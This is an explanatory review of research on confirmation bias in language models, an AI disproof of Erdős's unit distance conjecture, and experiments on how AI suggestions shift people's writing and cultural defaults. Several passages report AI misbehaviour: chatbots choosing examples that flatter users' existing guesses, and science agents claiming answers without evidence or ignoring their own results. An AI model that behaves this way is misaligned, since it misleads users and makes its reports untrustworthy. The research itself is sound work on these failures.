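Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the task for language models and illustrate it with short games. Two of the games start from the numbers 12, −36, −36, and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even.

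In the failed game, the model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. Both sets happen to contain only even numbers, so neither test could have exposed the mistake.

In the successful game, the model starts with the same guess but tests 2, 4, 6, in which the last two numbers differ. The set fits the hidden rule, so the guess must be wrong. The model then guesses that all three numbers must be even and tests 2, 4, 5, which does not fit the hidden rule, as the new guess predicts.

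### Language models play the game

In the full experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues ran 80 games of 45 rounds with each model. In every round, the model guessed the hidden rule, proposed a test and learned whether the test fitted the rule. It got no feedback on the guess. Each starting set fitted four rules, and each of the four was the hidden rule in one game. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "all positive", "non-increasing" and "contains a prime".

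Eight models played the game, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper counts these as eleven models. All eleven proposed more tests that fitted their guesses than tests that contradicted them, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success ranged from 6 per cent of games for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios generally found the rule more often.

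The three models that played in both modes complicate this picture.

| Model | Games won: without reasoning, with reasoning | Contradicting tests per fitting test: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6%, 21% | 0.35, 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23%, 34% | 0.72, 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33%, 41% | 0.50, 0.14 |

Reasoning raised success in all three, yet the ratio fell. The models must have improved in some other way, perhaps by thinking of more candidate rules or by making better use of the answers they received.

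Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the player to pick one feature of the previous example and test a set with the opposite feature. "Dual-Goal" labels sets that fit the rule DAX and sets that break it MED, and asks the player to describe both kinds. This gives the player a reason to look for sets that break the rule.

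With these instructions, average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent. Those averages match only the six runs with reasoning. The five runs without reasoning averaged 19 per cent before the instructions, 25 per cent with Think-in-Opposites and 13 per cent with Dual-Goal. The instructions usually raised the ratio of contradicting tests too, but QwQ-32B's success under Think-in-Opposites rose from 50 to 59 per cent while its ratio barely moved, from 0.36 to 0.37. Part of the benefit may therefore be unrelated to confirmatory testing.

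Models can also learn the habit through training. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests that a model had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites instruction. The fine-tuned models then won more games without seeing the instruction. They also improved at a different game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The 8-billion-parameter model became better at correcting its own mathematics too. With up to five retries, it solved 60 per cent of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33 per cent before fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance. Confirmation bias is not an unavoidable result of learning from old text, since a modest amount of fine-tuning can weaken it.

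### When a confirming test is a good test

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected to the usual reading of Wason's task. They argued that testing cases that fit a guess is often sensible, because such a test can also refute the guess. This depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, and *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relationships one by one. The number rules in the table are invented examples.

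| The guess is … | Guess | True rule | Tests that can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | even numbers going up by two | increasing numbers | only sets that break the guess |
| too broad | increasing numbers | even numbers going up by two | only sets that fit the guess |
| partly right | increasing numbers | all even | either kind |
| entirely wrong | increasing numbers | decreasing numbers | either kind |

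Wason's game is an example of the first case, the only one in which testing cases that fit the hypothesis is useless. Klayman and Ha also showed that this strategy is nearly the most efficient one when what you are looking for is rare. A doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease learns more from examining patients who have the suspected cause than from examining random healthy people.

Jhaveri and colleagues accept that a test that fits a guess can refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, but they keep Wason's method because their hidden rules are generally broad. "Contains a prime" is broad, but another of their rules, "all cube numbers", is not. Only nine whole numbers between −99 and 100 are cubes, so only 729 of the 8 million possible sets of three satisfy it. Suppose a model starts from −27, 8, 27 and guesses that exactly two of the numbers are odd. If it tests 3,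 4, 5, which fits the guess, the answer "no" refutes the guess. This still counts as a confirming test in the ratio. A ratio of 0.14 therefore means that about seven in eight tests fitted the model's guess, though some of those tests may still have been useful.

Bertolazzi and colleagues designed a game that largely avoids the problem. The player sees three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, while the hidden rule is a broader category, such as animals. Most first guesses are then too narrow, and only testing an item outside the guessed category can reveal this. To check, the researchers had a language model label how each guess related to the hidden rule. For almost every player, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the rounds.

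Here, 12 models played 100 games each, and those that made more confirmatory tests (tests that fitted their own guess) found the rule less often. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, won 75 per cent of its games, and only 27 per cent of its tests were confirmatory. The models without reasoning won at most 41 per cent, and between 66 and 82 per cent of their tests were confirmatory. Two small reasoning models did worse than all the models without reasoning.

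These results seem to contradict the finding that reasoning did not raise the ratio. The difference may arise because this study used newer models, or because testing outside the guess is nearly always the right choice in its game. The comparison by Jhaveri and colleagues isolates the effect of reasoning better, since it switches reasoning on and off in the same model.

Failure also had a second source, because a player that tests its guesses properly can still fail if it never thinks of the true rule. In 92 per cent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter.

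### Changing an answer after new evidence

Good tests help only if the player uses the results. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models change their answers when new evidence defeats an earlier conclusion. For example, if birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. The researchers replaced words like "bird" and "penguin" with invented ones such as "Kitylu" so that models could not answer from memory. After each new fact, they asked again whether the conclusion held.

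Their measure of confirmation bias uses only cases in which the model's previous answer was "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after a supporting fact − accuracy after a defeating fact.

The experiments tested two types of reasoning. In default reasoning, a general rule holds unless an exception arises. In inheritance reasoning, members of a category have its properties unless something blocks them. The table shows some of the gaps.

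| Model | Default reasoning | Inheritance reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Its size matters more than this count, because one of the 17 is a negligible gap of 0.01, for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning. At the other extreme, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5 per cent of the defeating facts in default reasoning. Reasoning before answering does not always remove the gap. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, but its gap in default reasoning was as large as that of Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning.

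A model that simply repeated its last answer would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, giving a gap of 1. The measure cannot distinguish this behaviour from a preference for supporting evidence. Answers to a second question, about the effect of the new fact, suggest that the models often identified the effect correctly but did not revise the conclusion to match. GPT-5-mini correctly identified a defeating fact as weakening the conclusion 95 per cent of the time, but it revised the conclusion only 20 per cent of the time. When Sadhu and colleagues asked the second question first, the gap for Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

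Agents that carry out scientific work show a similar weakness. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that analyse biological data. Harmless changes, such as renaming genes, left 98 per cent of answers the same, as they should. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, Claude agents still earned 77 per cent of the credit for giving it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examines records of agents' work and reports that agents ignored a result they had obtained in 68 per cent of the records, and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26 per cent.

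### When a user's guess comes back as evidence

A model can also mislead a user who has no confirmation bias at all, if it chooses its examples to suit what the user already believes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe the mechanism mathematically. A user has seen some data *d*₀ and holds each hypothesis *h* with probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The user tells the chatbot one of these hypotheses, and the chatbot replies with an example *d*₁ that it picked to fit. If the user treats the example as independent evidence, then on average

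E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The average belief is the same after the conversation as before it, but individual beliefs still change. If half of a group starts out favouring one rule and half another, and everyone receives examples that fit their own guess, each person becomes surer while the group remains evenly split.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of Wason's game with GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new set of numbers. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups.

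| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instruction produced much the same results as one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, whose chatbot praised them enthusiastically, 11.8 per cent found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm than the flattery.

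The comparison between random and default examples is the strongest evidence, since the difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. About 16 per cent of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group, so the measurement of the large fall in confidence may be slightly inaccurate. Batista and Griffiths also caution that people care little about number rules and might respond differently to political or social questions.

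Access to a search engine does not necessarily prevent confirmation bias, because the user's guess can shape the search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about invented people and events, along with a small collection of documents to search. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure, and asked the model to check it. This reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 42. Luna tended to include the wrong name in its searches, which brought up documents that supported it, and the share of trials in which any opposing document appeared fell by 55.5 points. Similarly, a model that searched for "toast breakfast Chennai" would find cafés that serve toast.

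Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy, so current models need not behave this way. Three other models lost 15 to 22 points even though they opened opposing documents nearly as often as before. Instructing models to look for evidence against the leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the opposing evidence.

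Adas and colleagues, by contrast, found that a user's stated opinion hardly changed models' yes-or-no answers. Their questions were about familiar subjects, such as gravity and abortion, on which models already have plenty of information. A user's guess may influence a model more when the model has no information about the subject, as in the invented worlds of Xiao and Yu. If so, users' assumptions would affect models' answers about little-documented cultures more than their answers about well-documented ones, though neither study tested this.

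### New ideas in mathematics

These experiments all concern tendencies. A stronger claim is that systems trained on past data cannot develop new understandings at all, because they can only repeat what the data contain. Mathematics is a clear test of this claim, because mathematicians keep good records of what nobody has yet proved.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitable grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is *n*^(1+*o*(1)), where *o*(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large values of *n* for which some arrangement has at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs.

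Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give an explicit ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is tiny, but any fixed amount is enough to refute the conjecture. They write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. The model therefore contradicted the prevailing opinion in its field, which it should have failed to do if the last link of the four-link claim were right.

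The proof depends on number fields, which are extensions of the ordinary fractions, and on results about them that mathematicians had published decades earlier. Erdős's grid corresponds to one simple number field, and the new step was to use an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated ones. The model's written reasoning includes the remark that this complexity might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

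The disproof refutes the strong claim as a general statement about systems trained on past data, even though a sceptic could call it recombination. Alon and colleagues describe human work on sphere packing and error-correcting codes that also takes these number fields into a new area, and that work was clearly original. If recombination does not count as a new idea, then much of human mathematics does not either.

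*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second system, a group of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, later arrived independently at the central structure of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's solution was a lucky accident. It also fits the finding of *Artificial Hivemind* that different models tend to produce similar answers, so new ideas from AI may be less varied than those from an equal number of people.

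### Do new ideas need a checker?

The mathematical result may not carry over to culture. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on taste, and a program such as Lean can verify it step by step. No comparable program can confirm an interpretation of why a community celebrates a festival in a particular way. Models may therefore be able to find new ideas only where a checker can identify them. This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

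Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a correct and original proof. A system that makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one, and a checker will find it. Without a checker, that proof would be lost among thousands of failed attempts. If human raters had to choose among the attempts, typicality bias could lead them to reject the original proof because it sounded odd.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes the related argument that the aims of a scientific investigation change as it proceeds and are hard to reduce to one score. A system that pursues a single score is therefore likely to discard an anomalous result that might have shown the aim needed revising. This is an argument about science, not an experiment on cultural interpretation, where the aims are probably even harder to score.

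The number games suggest that a checker alone is not enough. The games give instant, perfect feedback on every test, yet GPT-4o found the rule in only 11 per cent of those run by Jhaveri and colleagues. A checker can reject only what a model submits, so a model that submits only cases it expects to pass learns little.

A model may not need a checker at the moment of discovery either. According to Alon and colleagues, OpenAI's model generated the mathematics of its disproof in one go, and people verified it afterwards. Automatic checkers may still have helped during training, if the model practised on problems with known answers.

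Cultural interpretations can also be checked to some extent. Suppose a model's interpretation is that guests in some town refuse food at first out of politeness. If so, they should usually accept a second or third offer, which an observer can check. Such checks are slow, and people within a community may disagree about what a custom means. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing for contested meanings than for patterns of behaviour.

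Missing information may instead explain the contrast between mathematics and culture. The answer to Erdős's question followed from the basic assumptions of mathematics, so the model could find it without new information about the world. A custom that arose last year cannot be deduced from earlier writing, so a model would need new information to learn about it, whether or not a checker exists.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving a model recent interviews with members of a community and asking it to describe their new custom. If missing information is the main problem, the model should describe the custom well, even though no program scores its answer. If the missing checker is the main problem, the model should drift back to the older and more familiar account. Until researchers run a test like this, the checker hypothesis remains open.

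### An experiment that would join testing and culture

Number puzzles do not measure cultural bias. A model could test its guesses about a number rule rigorously and still suggest toast for breakfast to everyone. It could also test them poorly and have no cultural bias.

The game designed by Bertolazzi and colleagues could be adapted to connect the two, since one of its broad categories is already food. Suppose the hidden rule is "dishes that contain grain", and a model plays two games:

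1. The first game starts with toast, pancakes and cornflakes. A natural first guess is "Western breakfast foods".
2. The second starts with idli, dosa and upma. A natural first guess is "South Indian breakfast foods".

Both guesses are too narrow in the same way, so only a dish from outside the guess can refute them. Idli would refute the first, and toast would refute the second. Researchers would count how often the model proposes such a dish and how many rounds it takes. If the model tests both guesses equally poorly, it has a general habit of confirmatory testing that favors neither culture. If it quickly looks beyond South Indian food in the second game but keeps proposing waffles and muffins in the first, its testing protects the dominant pattern from refutation.

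The experiment would need to cover many cuisines and other practices, such as wedding gifts and greetings, and local people would need to check the examples. Researchers would have to confirm beforehand that the model can identify the dishes and their ingredients. Otherwise, it might drop the South Indian guess early only because it had run out of South Indian dishes to name.

To find the cause, researchers could run the games on versions of one model saved after each stage of later training. OLMo's developers publish such versions. A difference that appeared only after preference training would suggest that the ratings caused it. A difference already present after supervised fine-tuning would have to come from an earlier source. Researchers could also ask the same models for breakfast suggestions without naming a place. If the models that protect Western guesses most strongly also suggest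 Western breakfasts most often, confirmatory testing and cultural defaults may share a cause. If the two are unrelated, confirmatory testing probably contributes little to the cultural bias that users see.

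## Studies of people who use AI: experiments and usage records

People's use of a culturally biased chatbot can strengthen the bias in later models only if the chatbot changes what they write or think, and their changed text or choices then reach the data that developers use to train those models. The first step may not happen, because people may ignore the chatbot's suggestions, or accept them in one email and write the next as they always have. Researchers can test this step by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. The second step is harder to observe, so researchers have looked for traces of it in records of what people write online and ask chatbots.

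### Writing with suggestions in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans received suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever they paused, up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, and they could press Tab to accept them. The others wrote without help.

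The model's suggestions were clearly biased at the start of a text. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers had not asked for American suggestions. The model adapted once a writer typed something that pointed to India.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect on the texts with the same kind of similarity score used in the studies of repetitive chatbot answers. They also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the numbers used to calculate the score.

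| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The emails are the most interesting case because a request for leave doesn't mention dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. For emails written with AI, the program was barely more accurate than always guessing "India", which would have been right 55 per cent of the time. There were only 65 such emails, so the program's exact accuracy is uncertain. AI reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both countries, so it is unlikely that the texts converged only because the software corrected Indian writers' English.

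A similarity score cannot show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with AI in each country with texts written without it in the other. Indian texts moved towards unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts moved towards unaided Indian ones by 0.12. The researchers conclude that AI pushes Indian writing towards Western styles. Both groups may instead have moved towards GPT-4o's own style, if that style is closer to American writing. This would also explain why texts within each country became more alike. The difference between the two shifts is less certain than it looks, because each text was compared with dozens of others and a few unusual writers could affect many of the scores.

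The content of the texts changed too. One Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, described lights, sweets, new clothes and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could fit many holidays. The choice of subject changed much less. Almost the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas without AI (3 of 24) as with it (5 of 36). Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 texts without AI and 16 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI changes how people write than that it changes what they like.

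The paper's abstract also reports that AI improved Americans' efficiency more than Indians', but the time savings do not show this. AI cut the time per text by 35 per cent for Indians and about 30 per cent for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inequality appears only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions. Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions they saw and Americans 19 per cent, so an Indian who wrote as fast as an American would tend to get a lower score. The measure also does not subtract a person's speed without AI, so a fast typist who accepted one useless suggestion would score very well.

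Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, used similar tasks with 149 people in the two countries. Among those who wrote under conditions like the original ones, AI supplied 51 per cent of the Indians' text and 22 per cent of the Americans', compared with 53 and 42 per cent in the original study. Indian participants again used suggestions more heavily, and the gap was wider. Because every participant in the newer study had AI, it could not test whether AI makes Indian and American writing more alike.

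### Email drafts in Japanese and English

AI can push Western writers towards non-Western styles, as well as the reverse. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, tested both directions with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who wrote in their own languages. Each person wrote three emails to a supervisor: a request for a favour, a disagreement and a refusal. They wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could request a finished AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect for the other, and edit it as they liked.

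The researchers counted signs of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and phrases like "would it be possible to", per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did when writing alone. The table shows how the count changed from the email a person wrote without a draft to the emails written with one.

| Writers | With a direct draft | With an indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
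| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Both groups' writing moved towards the draft, and it moved much further when the draft differed from their own habits. This is largely because, on average, between 87 and 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If someone who normally uses eight polite markers per 100 words takes nine-tenths of an email from a draft that has four per 100, the email will have about 4.4 per 100 (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8). If the draft also has eight, the rate will stay at eight.

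Individual differences almost disappeared too. According to the researchers' statistical model, a person who used one more marker than a colleague in the unaided email used only about 0.07 more in the emails written with AI. Some of this narrowing would occur even without AI, because a single email is an imprecise measure of a person's style.

The experiment probably exaggerates the mismatch people meet in practice, because Sakai and colleagues chose the most contrasting drafts. Gemini wrote one of the direct drafts from an English prompt, and Japanese participants received a translation. Japanese prompts produced drafts that averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for English prompts. A Japanese employee who asks for help in Japanese would therefore often get a draft closer to the local style.

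The main analysis also covers only people who called up both drafts. That left out 3 of 89 Japanese participants but 50 of 139 Americans, some of whom said they preferred to express themselves in their own words. Having a draft available had no effect on those people. The results describe what happens to an email when its writer uses AI, and nobody checked whether participants later wrote differently without it.

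### Bias that grows between people and AI

Keeping a draft is different from learning from it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI can change the judgements people make before they see its answer. Their main experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time.
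2. An image classifier trained on those 5,000 answers and then judged new groups. It answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time.
3. Another 50 people judged groups of faces, saw the classifier's answer after each one and had a chance to change their own. Before they met the classifier, they answered "sad" 50 per cent of the time. While working with it, their first answers were "sad" 56 per cent of the time on average, and 61 per cent in the last of six blocks.

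The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot trained it again on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", and its answers had the same bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. If labels are random, a classifier makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common one.

People did not have this effect on each other. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's, they answered "sad" 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent beforehand, a difference that could be chance. Part of AI's influence came from people's beliefs about it. Those who thought the classifier's answers came from a person picked up less of its bias, answering "sad" 55 per cent of the time in the last block. People who saw human answers labelled as AI also reached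 55 per cent.

In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points. Their own estimates, which they gave before seeing the algorithm's, went from 0.6 points too high on average to about 2.7. An accurate algorithm instead reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured effects were equally strong.

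The third experiment came closest to a cultural question. The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw the generated pictures, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 per cent. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28 to 27 per cent. Some participants may have taken the pictures as information about the profession, or guessed what the researchers were looking for.

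People's judgement did change in these experiments, but none of the tasks measured culture. The faces and dots had right answers, so more bias meant more error, whereas a person who starts to describe Diwali differently has not made a mistake in the same sense. Glickman and Sharot also did not retrain the classifier on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they did not create a complete feedback loop. They did not test how long the bias lasted either.

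### Looking for convergence in public writing

If AI influences many people's writing in the same way, online writing should have become more similar after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers often test this by tracking the average similarity of posts on a website. Liu and Shu (2026) found in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that these scores can depend more on the length of posts than on their content.

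Liu and Shu returned to an earlier study by Liu, which had found that comments by conservatives on a Reddit forum began to converge after late 2022, while those by liberals on a similar forum changed much less. The data were 6.06 million comments from the two forums, posted from 2019 to 2025. To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 long comments to different lengths. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words, an increase eight times the size of the convergence in the earlier study.

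Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. The similarity score fell and levelled off with them, which looked like a change in trend caused by AI. As a check, the researchers replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any year. This removed all information about what conservatives were writing at the time, but it still reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups. When the researchers compared only comments of similar length, the apparent effect of ChatGPT disappeared.

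The same thing happened with 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two technical sites seemed to converge sharply after ChatGPT appeared. But they had also become longer, and the replacement test reproduced all of the apparent convergence. The corrected scores showed no convergence on these sites.

The corrected scores showed one case of convergence on Reddit. Left-wing and right-wing commenters became much more alike between 2019 and 2022, but they stopped converging before ChatGPT was released. Something other than a chatbot must have caused this, so attributing even a real loss of variety to AI requires further evidence.

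These findings do not undermine the experiment in India and the United States, because its texts were of similar length in all four groups and it compared people who wrote in the same period instead of following a trend. Liu and Shu also re-analysed an earlier experiment on short stories, and confirmed that people who received an idea from AI wrote stories that were more alike. Narrowing therefore appears when researchers compare texts written with and without AI, but not in these forums as a whole. Perhaps few of the posters used AI, or those who did used it in different ways. The forums are in English and mostly concern American politics and technical or academic subjects, so a lack of convergence there is weak evidence of how people write in India or Japan.

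### Conversations before and after a new model

Qiu and colleagues, who proposed the mathematical model of lock-in, looked for signs that what people ask chatbots was becoming less varied. They used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 model families. The conversations were collected over a year on a website not run by OpenAI. The researchers left out about 98,000 that looked automated.

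A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", which produced about 5.4 million. Software then arranged these in a tree, with small clusters of related concepts inside larger ones. Idli and dosa might share a small cluster of South Indian breakfasts, whereas idli and tax law might have nothing in common except the whole tree. The measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. It can be written as

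*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*t*) / log *T*,

where *T* is the number of concepts in the whole tree and *t* is the number in the pair's smallest shared cluster. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If every pair shares only the whole tree, the average of *T*/*t* is 1 and *D* is 1. If every pair shares a cluster of 1,000, the average is 1,000 and *D* is 0.5.

The score is very sensitive to repetition. If 99 per cent of pairs share only the whole tree but 1 per cent consist of the same concept twice, the average of *T*/*t* is about 10,000 and *D* drops to 0.33. A fairly small number of people who keep asking about one thing could therefore lower the score a lot, even if everyone else's interests stayed just as varied.

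The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, their diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

They then examined three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most influences on what people ask, such as the growth of the site, change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. Five alternative measures gave broadly similar results for two of them. For the third, the later update of GPT-3.5 Turbo, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant downward bend, and one showed a slight upward bend.

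Changes in who used the service could produce such a bend without anyone's interests narrowing. If a new version were better at writing sermons, for example, and a few hundred preachers started using the site, diversity would fall even though every user was as curious as before. To reduce this problem, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users and compared each person's conversations before and after the switches, adjusting for time, language and other factors. All six measures pointed to lower diversity afterwards, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

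Following individuals does not rule out every other explanation. The same person may ask about many subjects while trying a new tool and later settle on the one task it is most useful for. People may also have divided their work differently between the two models, especially since the GPT-4 records have a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this division explains the large differences for value-related concepts, but they leave the cause open.

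The feedback explanation also holds only if the new versions learned from recent users. Qiu and colleagues assume that they did, but the logs contain no information about OpenAI's training data. A new version could change what people ask simply because it has different abilities, even if its developer had not trained it on any conversations.

This score can also fall without a loss of culture, since a person who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be just as religious as before. The software recorded every concept in English, whatever language the user wrote in, and the researchers did not measure which cultures' concepts became rarer. They describe their results as early-stage evidence and suggest that AI companies run randomised trials. A company could, for example, give a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users and compare the two groups' questions over the following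 months. It could also compare a version trained on recent conversations with an otherwise identical one that was not.

### From people's writing back to training data

Agarwal and colleagues warn that texts written with biased suggestions could become training data and make the next models more biased, but their experiment ended when participants submitted their texts. Some reuse of machine-written text is deliberate and documented, as with the synthetic half of the K2-Horizon corpus. Machine-written text that enters a corpus through ordinary web pages is harder to trace, because those pages seldom include information about how they were written.

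A few contributors can change the mix of text most in languages with few web pages. Suppose people have written 10,000 pages in a language, and one enthusiast uses translation software to add 5,000 encyclopedia articles. A third of the language's pages are then machine-translated. Adding 5,000 pages in English would make no noticeable difference. State media's large share of the Uyghur text in FineWeb2 shows how much a few publishers can matter when there is little other text.

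Cleaning could further increase the share of translated pages. If a filter kept 80 per cent of the tidy translated articles but only 35 per cent of the human pages, many of them short or in mixed language, the filtered corpus would contain 4,000 translated pages and 3,500 human ones. A model trained on it would learn the translation software's mistakes as correct usage, much as a classifier learns from its own wrong labels. The translated articles would also mostly cover the subjects of the originals. This might lead the model to favour Western names and dishes, as in the earlier experiment, where a simple model trained on Arabic Wikipedia favoured them more than one trained on local news did.

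These figures are invented, and the real ones would differ from language to language. To measure them, researchers could ask native speakers to identify machine-translated pages in a sample of crawled web pages, then count how many pass the filters. They could then train two otherwise identical models, one with those machine-translated pages and one without, and test both on local knowledge and defaults.

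Even if AI-assisted text does reach the training data, the bias need not grow. Suppose 60 per cent of Indians who write about Diwali without help mention worship, but a chatbot mentions it only 20 per cent of the time. If half of all writers publish the chatbot's text unchanged and the other half write without help, 40 per cent of the new texts will mention worship. A second chatbot trained only on these texts about Diwali, and matching their proportions, would mention worship 40 per cent of the time, which is closer to the rate among unaided writers than the first chatbot was. With the same division of writers, a third chatbot would mention it 50 per cent of the time and a fourth 55 per cent.

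In this example, the writers who work without help bring the share of texts that mention worship back up. If they began to imitate what they read and also mentioned worship only 40 per cent of the time, the new chatbot would match them and the share would stay at 40 per cent. Preference training that favoured familiar text could also keep the share low. A real chatbot would learn from many other texts as well, so it might remain biased for the original reason, the shortage of Indian writing, even without a feedback loop.

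Whether a culture narrows in this way therefore depends heavily on what people do when they are not using AI. The writing experiments measured texts that people wrote with AI. Glickman and Sharot found changes in unaided judgement, but these concerned faces, dots and photographs within a single session. Sakai and colleagues suggest tracking people's writing before, during and after a period of using AI. If Japanese employees still wrote more directly months after losing access to the AI's direct drafts, that would be evidence of a lasting change in their habits.

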